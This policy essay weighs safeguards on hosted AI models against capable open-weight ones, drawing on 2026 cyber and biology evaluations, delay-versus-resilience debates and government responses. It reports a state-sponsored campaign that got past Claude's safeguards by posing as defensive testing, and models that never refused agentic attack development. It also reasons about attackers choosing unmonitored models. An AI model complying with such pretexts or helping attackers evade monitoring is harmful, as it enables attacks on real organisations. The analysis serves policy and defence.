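The open-weight models of 2026 are much more capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the strongest open-weight model when it appeared in June. Its distance from the frontier varied widely by subject. On a hard test of general science knowledge, it scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

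GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI measured compliance without checking whether the answers were correct, so the biology results show weak safeguards but leave the amount of uplift unknown.

Kimi K3 was stronger at hacking than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. On the separate test of building attacks, Kimi K3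 never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

Britain's AISI uses long simulations as well as short puzzles because an attacker has to carry out a plan over many steps. The simulated network was still easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, the model's mistakes set off no alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way in.

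### Does restricting hosted models still make sense?

Many people think restrictions on hosted models are pointless now that such capable models are free to download. Their argument depends on four premises.

1. An open-weight model is about as good at the harmful task as the hosted one.
2. The people of concern are able to get it running.
3. They would switch to it if the hosted model refused.
4. Restricting the hosted model has no other benefit.

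If all four are true, the restriction burdens lawful users and prevents nothing.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the task. It was close to true for Constantinides and Quick's laboratory question but false for the hardest hacking tasks in the summer of 2026, when the best hosted models could take full control of targets on which Kimi K3 failed every time. No public test compares how much open and hosted models help people recover a dangerous virus in the laboratory.

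The second premise is true of a state laboratory or a well-organised criminal group. A beginner can rent access to a large open-weight model without owning special equipment, so running one isn't much of an obstacle for many people either. But someone who rents is again dealing with a provider, which has payment records and could monitor use. Running a large model in complete privacy takes expensive hardware and some skill.

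The evidence on the third point is mixed. The banned platform automatically switched to models that refused less. But another researcher in Anthropic's five cases kept using Claude for weeks, although the classifiers left only its weakest models available. Anthropic judged that those models provided mostly clerical help. Hackers also kept using Claude when open-weight models were available, and one group ran attacks for about three weeks using access it had stolen from a company. Perhaps they valued quality and convenience above secrecy. However, Anthropic sees only people who use its service, so its cases leave out anyone who went straight to an open-weight model.

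The fourth premise is the weakest. The provider of a hosted model can notice a dangerous plan, warn other companies and preserve evidence, even when the model's refusals add little protection. Those benefits disappear if the provider stops checking how the model is used.

If open-weight models make hosted safeguards useless, that is a reason to want fewer dangerous open releases, not just fewer safeguards. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, so an American rule alone would not stop the strongest ones from appearing.

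### Slightly worse, but private

The hardest case for safeguards on hosted models is an open-weight model just behind the frontier that is free to download and that nobody monitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone, 6% with the open-weight model and 10% with the best hosted model if it had no safeguards. If the hosted model refuses to help, the chance falls to 6% for attackers who switch to the open-weight model and to 2% for those who give up on AI. If half of them switch, the average is 4%, so the refusals prevent 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded, even though a good substitute is freely available.

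Now suppose that the hosted model has no refusals but its provider has a 50% chance of spotting the plan and getting it stopped. The hosted model then offers only a 5% chance of success. A careful attacker would choose the worse model because it is private, so monitoring would have cut their chance of success from 10% to 6%. Adding refusals to the hosted model would make no further difference to them. Refusals and reports are most likely to stop careless people, who don't think about monitoring.

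Privacy also lets an attacker fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. If Kimi K3's true success rate on a network like the simulated one were 10%, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. But it succeeded once in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The owners of a defended network might also notice the failures. In biology, each failed attempt uses up materials and takes weeks of work, so a small gap in the quality of advice could matter more.

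The case for refusals weakens as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. In the example, if the open-weight model also offered a 10% chance, refusals would help only against people who didn't switch to it. It would then be hard to justify refusing a laboratory that needs the answer. It would be better to act on the ingredients, the DNA orders and the networks under attack, because controls there don't depend on which model the person used.

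### What open release is good for

Open-weight models let a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to another company. They let a scientist repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which is impossible with a hosted model if the provider has retired it. They keep working if another government orders a provider to cut off foreigners, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In poorer countries, being able to get a good answer for five cents may determine whether people use AI for research at all.

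Openness also helps safety work. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without asking Z.ai. To measure the full capabilities of American models, CAISI needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. The experiments on filtering training data also depended on researchers being able to retrain a model and test what knowledge remained.

These benefits come mostly from abilities that are not dangerous, so a developer could withhold a few hazardous abilities and keep most of the benefits. A ban on all capable open-weight models would be poorly targeted, because it would take the hospital's model away along with the attacker's. It would be much better targeted to test each model under worst-case conditions before release and hold back any version that gives substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon. The developer would have to decide this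 before publishing the file, and the approach would restrain only developers who are willing or legally required to follow it.

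## What a delay is worth

If open-weight models keep catching up with hosted ones, most restrictions on a hosted model will only delay offenders' access to a capability. That is a failure if the aim is prevention, which means keeping the capability from them for good, but a control can also aim at delay. Encryption export rules probably slowed ordinary users for some years, and precursor controls disrupted the methamphetamine market for between four months and about two years. The value of a delay depends mostly on what people do during it.

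### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer". This is the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments and companies know what offenders will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

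Toner starts from two opposite trends in cost. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching a level someone has already reached gets cheaper, because algorithms and chips improve. She therefore separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Limiting how many players can build the world's most powerful models is a frontier target, and a government can pursue it by watching a few enormous data centres. Stopping novices from getting enough help to attack a power grid is a fixed-capability target, and that help becomes available to more people every year.

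Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today and that the cost falls by nine-tenths every two years. It will cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. Even if regulators remained equally diligent, by then they would have to watch anyone with $10,000 instead of perhaps 20 companies. Something similar has already happened with GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, about four years after its release, 29 organisations had trained models using more computation than GPT-3 did.

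Models also get cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more invasive and less effective.

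She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing open versions of a new capability, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, for example with uplift trials, so that it starts earlier. Better forecasts place almost no burden on lawful users.

### Lasting control, short delay or resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want lasting nonproliferation, meaning that terrorists and small hostile states should not get dangerous AI at all. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name each chip's recipient, inspectors would visit data centres, and chips would report their location and shut down in an unauthorised country. AI companies would guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and build safeguards into the models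 they offer.

They worry most about the publication of model weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, because nobody could take the weights back once they were public. They credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from such weapons rare. They also expect China to cooperate out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

Toner thinks this is the wrong approach to misuse on any timescale longer than a couple of years. She supports a short delay, provided people use it for large, urgent defensive projects. For cyber security, she suggests preparing the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes DNA screening, vaccines that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better disease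 detection. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prioritize resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their model is the internet, where worms once did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded with safer browsers, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

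Kapoor and Narayanan accept some light restrictions. They think voluntary testing before release could help if it gave defenders more time. They object more strongly to measures that act before anyone has shown harm, burden people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking.

### Where they disagree

The three camps agree more than their slogans suggest. All of them favour screening DNA orders, and none opposes every restriction. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that companies cannot realistically protect their weights from a superpower. The camps disagree about how long the lag can last, whether defenders can finish their work in that time, and how intrusive enforcement would have to be.

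Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay things by a few months at most. Hendrycks and colleagues expect more from chip controls because computing power predicts a model's performance with a correlation above 95%. That correlation shows that more computing power makes better models, but not that the amount needed for a particular ability stays the same, and Toner argues that it falls.

Nobody in this debate is sure that defenders can finish in time. If several new threats arrive within a few years, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires Congress, many agencies and countless local bodies to work together, and that the US government is bad at this. That is a serious weakness in their plan, but lasting nonproliferation also needs a competent government, and for much longer.

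The chip proposal itself gives some support to Toner's fear about enforcement. Hendrycks and his co-authors want officials to verify the disposal of obsolete chips so that nobody quietly resells them. Old chips can do more as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to track a growing stock of ageing hardware. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong controls to say in advance where they would stop. Would they ban open-weight models, license every release, or limit where researchers can travel?

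A supporter could answer that one engineered pandemic would do more damage than decades of inspections. That answer is good only if the inspections would still work once the ability had become easy to acquire.

### How far open models trail

Researchers have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models most carefully for hacking. AISI matches each new open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performs as well, then counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model from February. On long simulated attacks, it did only about as well as one from the previous November.

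The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out the same month. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 also trailed them on the 32-step simulated company network, completing 17 steps to their 28.5.

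UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. The American models also ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them.

The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. By July, Kimi K3 could complete such an attack in one of ten attempts. If the two simulations were comparable, open models took less than four months to start succeeding occasionally, but they were still much less reliable than the best closed ones. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a similar pattern. Every publicly tested model scored zero on one of Irregular's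 tests at the end of 2025, closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

More recent estimates are close to AISI's earlier findings. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches that figure for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same, while the models anyone can download had become better at hacking.

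Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's results suggest that it kept much of its hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell how much the removal reduced that ability without a version trained on all the data for comparison.

These figures are an imperfect guide to the buffer. They measure the gap on the day each open model is released, when it is smallest. They also come from a period with few limits on open releases, so they don't show how long the lag could last under strict rules. But American chip controls were in force throughout. Chinese companies still produced the leading open-weight models, though the lag might have been shorter without those controls.

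Some attackers don't wait for an open model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers presented their requests to Claude as defensive testing and used it to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Only a few intrusions succeeded, but the buffer did not protect those targets.

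### Delay with and without a defence

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new hacking ability does $10 billion of damage a year once it is widely available, or $100 billion over ten years. A control that delays the spread by *d* years avoids *d* × $10 billion of damage in total. A one-year delay saves $10 billion, and then the damage begins at the full yearly rate.

Now suppose that defenders start work on the day the ability first appears, and that their defence, once finished, prevents 80% of the damage. Suppose also that the ability spreads immediately unless a control delays it. The table shows the total damage over ten years.

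| | No defence | Defence takes 1 year | Defence takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $100 billion | $28 billion | $44 billion |
| One-year delay | $90 billion | $18 billion | $34 billion |

A one-year delay avoids $82 billion in damage if a defence is finished in that year, about eight times as much as the delay alone avoids. If the defence takes three years, offenders can do full damage for two years, and total damage rises from $18 billion to $34 billion, which is still far less than with no defence.

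But in every column, the delay itself saves only $10 billion, and the rest of the benefit comes from the defence. That benefit counts towards the value of the delay only if defenders would not otherwise have done the work, perhaps because they needed early access to the best models. A delay could even do harm if it makes everyone relax. If it led defenders who would have finished in one year to take five, the total would be $50 billion, compared with $28 billion without the delay.

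A delay also becomes less valuable once the defence is ready, because each further year then saves only $2 billion. If the defence takes one year to build, a control that costs lawful users $4 billion a year is worth keeping for that year but not afterwards. A government that uses a control to gain time should therefore decide at the start what would allow it to lift the control.

Yearly averages work poorly for a rare catastrophe, because a defence that arrives afterwards can't undo it. If the chance of an attack that kills millions is 2% a year, two unprotected years carry a risk of about 4%. In that case, even a delay that ends without a defence might be worth a lot.

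### Weeks for software, years for vaccines

A software company that learns of a flaw can often release a fix within weeks, so a lag of four to seven months leaves plenty of time to write one. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, recently patched more than a thousand in a month. Both figures come from the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

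A fix protects nobody until people install it, and that can take years, as the export-grade encryption left on web servers showed. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the wrong computer, but a hospital that lets an agent repair its network could lose access to patient records.

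Biological defences take longer to create. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast and built on years of earlier research. Rules can take even longer. The American replacement for the DNA screening framework is more than a year overdue. A buffer of four to seven months would cover very little of this work.

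Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. Someone can use a hacking agent the day they download it, but a person with good biological advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The total delay in biology is therefore longer than the lag between models, though nobody knows by how much.

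The work takes so long that people have to start it before they are sure the danger is real. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI said, in early 2025, that its models were close to being able to help novices create them. DNA screening, protective masks and spare hospital capacity would all help, whatever the pathogen turns out to be. Hospital capacity is especially valuable because it can still save lives if the other defences aren't ready in time.

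### What governments did with the time

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivals Mythos 5, became available to download. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, defenders had about seven months before people could download a model with similar ability.

Governments spent much of that time testing models and issuing warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of the coming change that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The American export order that month left defenders without Anthropic's two best models for up to 18 days. Software companies did much of the practical work by releasing patches at a record rate.

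The large projects Toner had in mind are less evident. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) still called for urgent investment in resilience and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming. One of the few recent efforts they could cite was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks.

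On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which warned of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software built for authorised security tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models, so open models were only part of the problem.

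Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the flood of newly discovered flaws, though the rise had apparently begun about two months before that. A government that waits for attack figures before preparing could therefore lose much of a four-to-seven-month buffer.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Organisations had already had years to adopt such practice, so a few more months of delay might not have helped much unless something else had changed, such as their budgets or legal duties. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience, but it also shows that resilience is hard to achieve without pressure.

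The next buffer has already begun. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, according to Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro had completed it. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model could match the OpenAI models in the first half of 2027. The NCSC responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours.
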